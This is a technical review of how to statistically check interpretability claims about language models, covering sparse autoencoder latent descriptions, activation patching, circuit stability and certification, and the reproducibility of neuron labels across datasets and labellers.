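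Paulo and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller autoencoders. Over 10 million tokens, about 10% of the latents fired fewer than 200 times in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and 30% did in one with 131,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, even 200 independent firings would give a latent's precision only to within about 10 percentage points.

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired in 10 million tokens, which was true of about 65% of the latents in their largest autoencoder. Some of these latents may be rare rather than dead, because a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens on average has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

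A network may represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The network may represent the others through combinations of latents, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts how many concepts such combinations could represent. With one latent per concept, a million latents can represent at most a million concepts. If a concept may also use a pair of latents, the limit is about 500 billion. Certifying a description for every latent would take 1,673 inputs without a mistake. Certifying one for every pair as well would raise that to 2,979 inputs, but would require about 890,000 times as many labels.

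Extra latents may not correspond to extra concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco latent in the smallest autoencoder became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks with a known number of meaningful features. As the autoencoder grew, the number of features found levelled off if the penalty on active latents was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak, because the autoencoder split single features into spurious parts.

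Autoencoders may also fail to find the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features. None recovered the full set, although they reconstructed the data almost perfectly. If this also happens in real networks, a low reconstruction error is no reason to expect a latent to match any single concept.

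### Feature absorption

A larger autoencoder can also make the description of a general latent less accurate. Suppose it has one latent for chess and another for chess openings. Training penalises each active latent, so on a passage about openings the autoencoder can use only the openings latent, which can also carry the information about chess. The chess latent then does not fire on openings, although it fires on other chess text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes this problem, called feature absorption, with the example of a "math" latent that fails to fire when an "algebra" latent does.

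Absorption lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged, so a checker who looks only at top activations will miss it. But a checker who suspects the openings latent of absorption can treat the passages where that latent fires as a separate stratum, as with the games in chess notation.

The same study measured how often latents fired on new text resembling their activating examples. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often the latents fired, and it appeared in smaller tests of all seven types of autoencoder. Absorption is only one possible cause of the decline. The study left out rare latents and those that didn't fire reliably on shortened passages, which excluded 79% of the latents in the largest autoencoders.

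Latents with good description scores can still have this problem. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages.

Direct measurements of absorption show a smaller change over a narrower range of sizes. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) reports an absorption score of 0.0139 for an autoencoder with 6,000 latents and 0.0167 for one with 16,000.

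One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which contains nested dictionaries and trains the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations on their own. This encourages general latents to keep firing. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that these autoencoders did best at moderate sparsity on SAEBench, a set of tests that includes absorption. But their latents still fired less reliably on similar text as the autoencoders grew.

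Zhang and colleagues prove that in some cases adding latents can't help. In a standard ReLU autoencoder, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If text on other topics lies between two chess passages in that space, any latent that fires on both passages also fires on the text between them. Requiring several latents to fire together doesn't solve this.

### Whether descriptions get worse with scale

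Early results were discouraging. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. That year, Zimmermann and colleagues published *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, whose title gives its main finding.

Descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents often score higher when the autoencoder or the language model is larger. Paulo and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of latents, and that descriptions of latents scored much higher than descriptions of neurons at every autoencoder size they tested. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the AUROC of descriptions also rose with the size of the language model. But it rose for models with randomised weights too, and their scores were sometimes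 similar to those of trained models. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that researchers understand a large model better.

The scores may be higher partly because the test is easier. The paper suggests that latents in larger autoencoders are more specific, which makes it easier to tell activating passages from others. Suppose a latent fires only on chess openings but is described as "chess". A sample of 100 random passages has only about a 10% chance of including one about chess, so the test will rarely reveal that the description is too broad.

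*FADE* (2025) found that narrower concepts had lower interpretability scores. Its explanation is that text written from a slightly inaccurate description may still activate a broad latent in a small autoencoder but fail to activate a narrow latent in a larger one. This fits the higher detection scores, because it is easier to tell a narrow latent's passages from random text than to describe exactly when the latent fires.

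The average for a whole model can also hide large differences between layers. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested its descriptions on three layers of Gemma 2 27B, and the results dipped markedly in the middle layer. The 9B model showed a similar pattern with much smaller differences.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared three sizes of autoencoder on each of two language models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 8 billion, and found that choices about the testing procedure accounted for most of the variation in scores. If one paper reports higher scores for a large model than another does for a small one, the difference may come from how each team wrote and tested the descriptions.

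## Checking causal claims and circuits

A description can correctly predict when a component fires and still be wrong about what the component does to the output. Testing a claim about effects requires an intervention, and each observation is then a pair of inputs instead of a single one. The result is usually the size of an effect, and the number of pairs needed depends on how much that size varies from pair to pair.

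### One intervention, step by step

A language model should continue the prompt "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". This task is known as indirect object identification (IOI). Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure the model's performance on it by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token. To find out whether a particular attention head contributes, a checker takes three steps (the numbers are invented):

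1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the difference in logits, say 3.0.
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt with other names, such as "When Sarah and Jamie went for a walk, April gave an apple to", and store the head's activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the stored activation in place of the head's own, and record the new difference, say 1.8.

The effect is the patched result minus the clean one:

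effect = 1.8 − 3.0 = −1.2.

According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most methods for finding circuits build on this procedure, called activation patching. It also works for a single connection between two components, called an edge, by swapping only what the later component receives from the earlier one.

The contrasting prompt determines what the effect means. Changing the names tests whether the head carries information about names, while setting its activation to zero tests what happens without its signal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) made contrasting inputs by adding random noise to the clean ones, and the circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise. The distribution D for a causal claim must therefore include a rule for producing the contrasting input.

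### How many pairs an average effect needs

A claim about what the head does in general is a claim about its average effect over D. Let μ be the true average and σ the standard deviation of the effect from pair to pair. With n independent pairs, the sample average is within about 1.96·σ/√n of μ with 95% probability. Keeping this margin to 10% of μ takes

n = (1.96·CV/0.1)² ≈ 384·CV², where CV = σ/|μ|.

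CV is the coefficient of variation, which measures how much the effect varies relative to its average.

| Coefficient of variation | Pairs for one edge | Pairs for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 577 |
| 1 | 384 | 2,310 |
| 2 | 1,537 | 9,240 |

The last column uses the union bound to divide the 5% chance of error among the edges. All these numbers rely on the normal approximation, which is unreliable if a few pairs have very large effects. Hoeffding's inequality can't replace it because differences in logits have no fixed limits.

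When a component has almost no average effect, the coefficient of variation is huge and a margin of 10% is impractical. The checker should set an absolute margin instead, such as ±0.05 logits. An average of zero doesn't show that the component has no effect. A head that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has a large effect on every prompt.

### Exact effects and fast approximations

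Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. Greater-Than uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should continue with a number above 73. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its average, so about 96 pairs would be enough for a typical edge.

Computation is a much bigger problem than the number of pairs. Exact measurement takes two forward passes for each edge on each pair, or 6.2 million passes for 96 pairs.

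Researchers therefore usually approximate the effects with gradients. A gradient gives the change in output per unit of change in an activation, for a very small change. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activations on the clean and contrasting inputs. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, because the output rarely changes linearly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all edges. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), EAP-IG's main computation is two forward passes and one backward pass per input.

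The approximate scores vary more. In the same experiments on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of EAP's scores often exceeded their average, so such an edge would need more than 384 pairs. EAP would still take far less compute than exact measurement, because even 1,537 pairs take only about 4,600 passes. But EAP's scores were also generally lower than the exact effects. Using more pairs brings the average closer to the approximation's own value, which may differ from the true effect.

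This can make the approximation useless for some tasks. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, found that gradient methods did not produce circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour reasonably well. The researchers therefore returned to exact patching and saved computation by testing only attention heads. Yin and colleagues avoid interventions by fitting a sparse regression to recorded activations. The regression shows which components' activations depend on which others, but does not estimate the causal effect of each edge.

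### Whether the same circuit comes back

To find a circuit, researchers usually score every edge on a dataset of pairs and keep the edges with the highest average scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested how much the circuit depends on the dataset. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, on three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement.

One of their methods was the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They also tried paraphrased prompts and fresh datasets from the same source. The table shows the average overlap between two circuits, measured by IoU (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit).

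| | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all models and tasks tested | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The researchers conclude that edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts.

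This explanation is hard to accept because fresh datasets also contain sampling noise. For an average score, two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. The gap in overlap suggests that the experiments differed in another way, such as the size or composition of the datasets. The circuits' errors also suggest this. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with fresh datasets. The bootstrap experiment probably exaggerates how much circuits would change if someone repeated the study with new data.

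The evidence that larger models have less stable circuits is also weaker than it looks. On indirect object identification (IOI), the bootstrap shows a large gap between GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, but the gap nearly disappears with fresh datasets (0.88 and 0.86). On subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small's overlap is 1.00, but its circuit has only one edge.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. In their own experiments, only that one-edge circuit passed. The threshold is much stricter for small circuits. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge share six of eight distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75, while two 20-edge circuits can differ in two edges and still reach 0.82. A high overlap doesn't make a circuit correct, since a method that always returned the same wrong edges would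 score 1.

### Why a cutoff turns small errors into different circuits

A small change in an edge's estimated effect can add the edge to a circuit or remove it, because an edge is included only if its effect is above a cutoff. Suppose ten edges have effects far above the cutoff and 20 have effects almost exactly at it. In any dataset, about half of those 20 will land above the cutoff by chance. Circuits found from two datasets will then share the ten strong edges and about five of the others, out of about 25 that appear in at least one circuit. The overlap is only about 0.6, even if every estimated effect is within 1% of the true value.

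Adding pairs makes an estimated effect more precise, but slowly. With a coefficient of variation of 1, it takes about 1,537 pairs to estimate an effect to within 5% and 38,400 to get within 1%. If an edge's effect is closer to the cutoff than this margin of error, its estimate can still fall on either side. The cutoff may also depend on the data. *APP* (2025) describes a method that sets it from the standard deviation of the average effects.

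Reporting how often each edge appears is therefore more informative than reporting a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard did this for 330 Greater-Than circuits, which they found in GPT-2 small by varying the data and the settings. Of the 32,491 possible edges, only 464 appeared, and about half of those were in at least 10% of the circuits. Only a handful were in more than 80%. A claim that one of these few edges matters has much better support than a claim about any complete circuit.

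### When many circuits fit equally well

More data can eventually settle the borderline edges, but it can't distinguish between circuits that behave identically. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that the researchers could test every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be interpreted as an average of 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

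Since all 85 circuits give the right answer on every input in the task, no number of inputs can show which one the network actually uses. Interventions didn't show this either. The researchers found 159 ways to match two different XOR algorithms to the network's neurons that passed every intervention test, even without the overly flexible alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to any network.

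The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so large models that do many things may have fewer explanations per task. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Something similar may happen in language models. In the 2026 study, two settings of the search gave Greater-Than circuits with 28 and 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their errors were almost the same (19% and 20%), although they shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). However, this could also mean that the error barely depends on which edges are in the circuit. On IOI, five circuits of three to 12 edges all had an error of 69%.

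Someone who only wants to predict or change the model's behaviour can use any circuit that works. Data can support the claim that a circuit reproduces the behaviour, but even a circuit that passes every test may not be "the" circuit for that behaviour.

### Testing a circuit that is already fixed

The simplest way to check a finished circuit is much like checking a description. For each new pair, the checker runs the full model on the clean prompt, then runs the circuit on the same prompt, with the activation of every component outside the circuit taken from the contrasting prompt. The two answers either agree or differ, so the zero-failure test applies. If they agree on 299 new pairs, the circuit differs from the model on less than 1% of prompts from D, at 95% confidence. This takes 897 forward passes, three per pair including the run on the contrasting prompt, regardless of how the researcher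 found the circuit.

Many studies instead report an average. *Failure by Interference* calls a circuit faithful if it accounts for 90% of the correct token's logit on average over the test set. A circuit can meet this standard and still fail badly on some prompts.

Shi and colleagues tested circuits for more than agreement. They examined two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into networks and four that researchers had discovered: IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits in smaller models. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. In each of three strict tests, the team assumed that the circuit had an ideal property, then looked for evidence against it.

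| Test | Starting assumption | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing any edge matters more than removing most randomly added edges | Induction and docstring |

Both built-in circuits passed all three tests. About half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

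A circuit can pass a test it should fail if there is too little data. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on only 24% of inputs, which is far from equivalence, yet a circuit like this would pass the equivalence test 73% of the time with only ten inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem. This makes the induction circuit's pass on the independence test hard to interpret, because its dataset had only 40 sequences of text.

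Two more flexible tests assume that a circuit fails unless the data show otherwise. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must be shown to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The sample now consists of random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100, so a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to pass at 95% confidence. If a circuit beats every random circuit drawn, a sample of 29 is enough.

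The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. This is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary, but beating random circuits is a weak requirement for an explanation. The comparison also uses one fixed dataset for each task, so it doesn't test the circuits on other prompts.

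The partial necessity test compares the effect of removing the circuit with the effect of removing a random one. All four circuits mattered more than random circuits of the same size built from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit failed the test when the random circuits could include any edge.

### Certificates for stability and for nearby inputs

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that small changes to the dataset would not change the circuit. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs any circuit-finding algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share τ of all possible runs, with 99.9% confidence, it is certified as part of the circuit. If it is absent from more than a share τ, it is certified as not part of it. Otherwise the method abstains. The guarantee covers up to

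r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down,

insertions, deletions or replacements of examples.

Replacements show where the formula comes from. If someone replaces r examples, a run deletes all of them with probability p^r, and in those runs the replacement makes no difference. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. If that share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ.

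Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit does not change, but the proof shows only that most runs would still make the same decision. If the share of runs making that decision fell from 0.95 to 0.6, the method would abstain on the edited dataset.

The image classifier experiments used 50 images per class with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a guarantee against changing a single image. The GPT-2 small experiments used 100 prompts per task and set p as high as 0.99 to certify up to 59 changes. At p = 0.99, a run keeps only one prompt on average. If the deletions are independent, as the theorem requires, 37% of runs keep none, so an edge can appear in more than 85% of runs only if the algorithm also selects it without any data. A guarantee against 59 changes may therefore reflect how the software handles an empty dataset.

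The certificate does not cover accuracy on new inputs, which Anani and colleagues measured separately. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. But the test for the crocodile circuit uses only pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit that is right where the full network is wrong also does not describe that network faithfully.

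In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a guarantee that covers new inputs, but only those close to chosen ones. They run a copy of the circuit alongside the full network on the same input. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output from its weights, then proves that the two outputs differ by at most a set tolerance for every input within a certain distance of the chosen inputs. In a second version, the inputs stay fixed and the guarantee covers every set of replacement activations that inputs from a given region can produce.

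They compared this on small image classifiers with the usual approach of checking only sampled inputs. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling, depending on the dataset, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the circuits found with the verifier stayed within it, and they were only slightly larger. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes with the verifier, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling. Current verifiers can't handle large language models.

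| Guarantee | What may vary | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure test on fresh pairs | Prompts drawn from D | The circuit disagrees with the model on at most a share ε |
| Sufficiency test of Shi and colleagues | The random circuit used for comparison | The circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, on one dataset |
| Anani and colleagues | Up to r examples in the dataset used to find the circuit | Most runs still include or exclude the same components |
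| Hadad and colleagues, input version | Every input near the chosen ones | The circuit's output stays within the tolerance |
| Hadad and colleagues, patching version | Every set of replacement activations from a region | The same, but only for the chosen inputs |

A checker could combine the first guarantee with the verifier. If a fixed circuit passes verification in the neighbourhood of each of 299 fresh random inputs from D, then at 95% confidence it stays within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhoods of at least 99% of inputs from D.

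### Finding a circuit can be harder than checking it

GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form 2^32,491 possible subsets, too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show that many versions of the search for circuits are computationally intractable, even with unlimited data.

The amount of computation depends on how small the circuit has to be. Hadad and colleagues describe the easiest target, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham call a quasi-minimal circuit. It is faithful, but removing at least one of its components would make it unfaithful. A binary search can find one because the full network is faithful and an empty one is not, so if the checker removes components in a fixed order, some removal must make the circuit unfaithful. For 32,491 edges, the search takes about 15 tests of faithfulness, though the circuit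 it finds may still contain thousands of useless edges.

Checking that no single edge can be removed without breaking the circuit could take up to about a billion tests, and a circuit that passes may still not be the smallest one that works. Suppose a network should output x₂, and a circuit adds three parts, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, where two equal values cancel out. Removing either copy of x₁ breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller one that works. Hadad and colleagues prove that a simple one-by-one search avoids this problem if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Real circuits may not meet this condition. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI circuit one after another, its faithfulness sometimes got worse and then better again.

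As more circuits are checked, the number of inputs needed grows far more slowly than the computation. By the union bound, about 33,800 prompt pairs are enough to estimate the error of every 20-edge circuit in GPT-2 small to within ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence. For all 2^32,491 circuits, 4.5 million pairs are enough. A program could generate that many pairs from templates, but no computer could run all the circuits on them. For one circuit fixed in advance, 738 fresh pairs give the same precision, however long it took to find the circuit.

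## Whether descriptions survive a repeat of the test

An audit on 738 inputs estimates a description's accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a second team repeats the audit on another 738 inputs, the two estimates will differ by at most 10 points at least 90% of the time. This holds only if both teams use the same component, input distribution and labeller. It does not cover a repeat on a retrained network or autoencoder.

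### Resampling one dataset

A researcher with only one dataset can simulate repeating the test by resampling the data with the bootstrap, as in the studies of circuits. Yan and colleagues find the concept that best matches the neuron in each of 100 resamples and count how often each concept is the best match.

They then build a concept prediction set by adding concepts, most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 resamples. If "chess" is the result 70 times, "board games" 20 times and "tournaments" 6 times, the set contains all three. With one search method, the 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the network has to process each input only once.

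The table compares two ways of describing neurons in image networks. NetDissect compares the places where a neuron fires in an image with regions that people labeled with a concept. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

| Network | NetDissect: resamples won by top concept | NetDissect: concepts needed to cover 90% | CLIP-Dissect: resamples won by top concept | CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed to cover 90% |
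|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.3 | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 7.0 | 53.7% | 5.6 |

These figures are averages over neurons. Neither method is more stable on all three networks, so a researcher can't assume that a method that gives stable labels on one network will do so on another. A low figure may exaggerate the problem if repeats of the test give near-synonyms, which count as different labels. As with circuits, a high figure doesn't mean the labels are correct.

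Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. One neuron's four labels were "merchandising", "slogan" and, twice, "signage". Another's were "sculpture", "reptiles" and, twice, "python". They conclude that labels describe neurons more accurately as the number of images grows, though they show only a few examples. This agrees with the bounds. For a list of 20,000 words, the margin on every candidate's accuracy falls from ±26 points with 100 images to ±1.2 points with 50,000, so using more inputs is the right remedy here.

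### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the prediction set S contains the right concept. They assume that the right concept is on the candidate list and that its true score beats every other candidate's by at least Δ. Let p be their upper limit on the probability that a search on one fresh dataset returns a wrong concept. With K resamples, of which the concepts in S won k(S), the main text gives

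P(S contains the right concept) ≥ Σ (K choose i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)^(K−i), with i running from 0 to K − k(S) − 1.

The proof in the appendix ends with p and 1 − p swapped compared with the formula in the main text. For K = 100, k(S) = 95 and p = 0.1, the main text's formula guarantees 2.4%, while the appendix's guarantees practically nothing.

The argument supports a much higher limit. If S misses the right concept, that concept won at most K − k(S) resamples, which is five in this example. For independent resamples, the main text's sum should therefore run from 0 to k(S) − 1. The error seems to come from a step in the appendix that sums the probabilities of at most t correct searches instead of at least t. The problem is also visible without the proof, because when S covers all 100 resamples, the printed sums have no terms and guarantee nothing, even though adding concepts to a set can't make it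 less likely to contain the right one.

However, the corrected formula can overstate the chance that S contains the right concept. Even if nine searches in ten return a wrong concept, the formula puts that chance at 94%. This would be correct for 100 independent datasets, but resamples of one dataset all share its sampling errors. If the right concept appears in one image in 1,000, a dataset of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The concept's IoU is then zero in every resample, so S will miss it no matter how many resamples the researcher draws.

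A researcher can make five searches independent by splitting the data into five separate parts, searching each part, and keeping the top concept from each. If each search is right at least half the time, all five are wrong with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. But each search then has only a fifth of the inputs.

It is also hard to show that a search finds the right concept half the time. With 50,000 inputs, 1,198 candidates and accuracy as the score, the theorem guarantees this only if the right concept's accuracy is at least about 1.8 percentage points higher than any other's. Two concepts that each appear in 0.1% of inputs can't differ in accuracy by more than 0.2 points, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for concepts this rare. The bootstrap is still an easy way to spot unreliable labels, because a label that changes between resamples would probably change on new data too.

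### Scores from a new draw

Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring of autoencoder latents with new draws of activating passages from the same corpus. They worked with about 250 latents at a time from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Their measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance between repeats of the same latent).

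An ICC of 1 means that every repeat gives a latent the same score. At 0, two scores of the same latent are no more alike than scores of two different latents. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell lists the value for Pythia first, then the value for Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of activating passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
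| Corpus | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Almost none of the differences between latents persisted on a new draw from the same corpus, which is the mildest way to repeat the test. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The average score over all latents changed little in most conditions, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

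The ICC can be near zero even when scores change little between tests, because if the latents' descriptions are all about equally good, a little noise will scramble their order. Suppose the true detection accuracy of latents averages 75% and varies between latents with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test on 20 passages has a standard error of about 10 points, which gives an ICC of about 0.5. Reaching 0.9 takes about 170 passages per latent. More inputs can fix this kind of failure, but anyone who picks the "most interpretable" latents from a small test should expect to pick different ones next time.

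### A different dataset

The best-known failure of a description on new datasets comes from a 2021 study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Neuron 221 appeared to be about the meaning of songs, historical events or objects in pockets, depending on the source of the sentences. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the network and showed annotators ten at a time, without telling them whether the ten were top-activating or random. The annotators covered 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of sentences.

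*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. Exact 95% intervals for the share of sets with a pattern are about 59% to 93% for neurons, 65% to 93% for random directions and 4% to 32% for random sentences. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is therefore well supported. It is less certain that neurons and random directions are nearly equal, because a true difference of 20 points either way would also fit the data.

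Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the changing meanings mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. A simple linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using its activations, so each collection occupies its own region of activation space. Sentences that are close together also tend to resemble each other. Within a region, the sentences at the far end of any direction will therefore have something in common, but what they share will differ between regions.

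Some patterns carried over between collections. In about a quarter of the word-neuron pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction within one collection. In about 6%, the word showed the same trend in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

To correct the description of neuron 221, the researchers needed inputs other than Quora questions, or a narrower claim such as "among Quora questions, the strongest activations are on questions about songs". The search had already covered 164,246 Quora questions, so more of them would not have helped.

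The newer results on autoencoder latents are harder to interpret. When van der Ben and colleagues switched between general web text, Wikipedia and computer code, a latent's score could change because the latent is specific to one kind of text. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general text. When latents were scored by simulation, the ten best on one corpus overlapped with the ten best on the other less than expected by chance. Much of this disagreement is probably noise, since a new draw from a single corpus causes similar disagreement. A checker should therefore measure how much scores vary within one corpus before attributing a difference to the change of corpus.

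### A different labeller

Detection scores stayed largely consistent when van der Ben and colleagues changed the model that wrote the descriptions, with ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85. But Gemini Flash judged the passages every time, so the experiment tests whether another model would describe the latents equally well, but not whether another labeller would agree that the descriptions fit.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a design that comes closer. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write descriptions of latents in GPT-2, and each then tests the other's descriptions on a separate set of articles. Both the writer and the judge change between the two halves of the experiment, so a difference in results could come from either. To separate the two effects, each model would also have to judge its own descriptions.

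If two labellers disagree about whether a news item on a chess champion's divorce is "about chess", testing more inputs will measure their disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it. The claim itself has to change, either by defining the concept more clearly or by naming the labeller in the certificate.

Human reviewers can notice things that scores don't measure. In *DECODE* (2026), reviewers compared descriptions written by several models with the passages that activated each latent. One reviewer saw that one latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", while another fired only on "state". Both descriptions were faithful, but the two latents divided the "sta" words arbitrarily. Two reviewers said interpretability scores had little or no influence on their decisions.

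Passages where a similar latent fires are therefore worth adding to a test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes, for each latent, up to 50 passages where that latent does not fire but a similar one does. A description such as "words beginning with 'sta'" would fail on the passages containing "state", which a random sample might not include.

### Inputs written to test the description

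In the classic test of this kind, in 2023, Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons chosen at random from the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons with the highest simulation scores. Both the network and the descriptions are now old, but the mistakes still show how descriptions can fail. A neuron described as firing on the word "most" fired on it in "for most people" but not in "the most talented artist". Another, described as firing on days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

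The descriptions still had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. To test whether a group of neurons might represent the concept together, Huang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the activations of 16 neurons with similar descriptions. F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from training a classifier rather than from choosing neurons by their descriptions.

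Different inputs would have exposed these errors sooner. A rare word will almost never appear in the five random passages used in the original scoring, but a model can write sentences containing it in seconds. But no number of observed activations could have revealed that the neurons lacked a causal role. For that problem, the researchers needed a different claim or an intervention.

Recent methods for describing latents include such inputs more often. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) scores each description both on text that a model writes to match it and on passages known to activate the latent. Overly broad descriptions do badly on the written text, which measures recall, and overly narrow ones do badly on the known passages, which measure precision. (The paper itself swaps the two terms.)

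*SAEExplainer* gives two examples of published descriptions that fail when tested on text written to match them. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, described one latent as firing on web development instructions, but text written from that description did not activate it at all. SAEExplainer's method linked the latent to the programming language Dart, and text written from this description activated it strongly. Neuronpedia linked the other latent to third-person singular verbs, but it fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. The developers chose these examples to show the strengths of their method, so the examples don't indicate how common such errors are.

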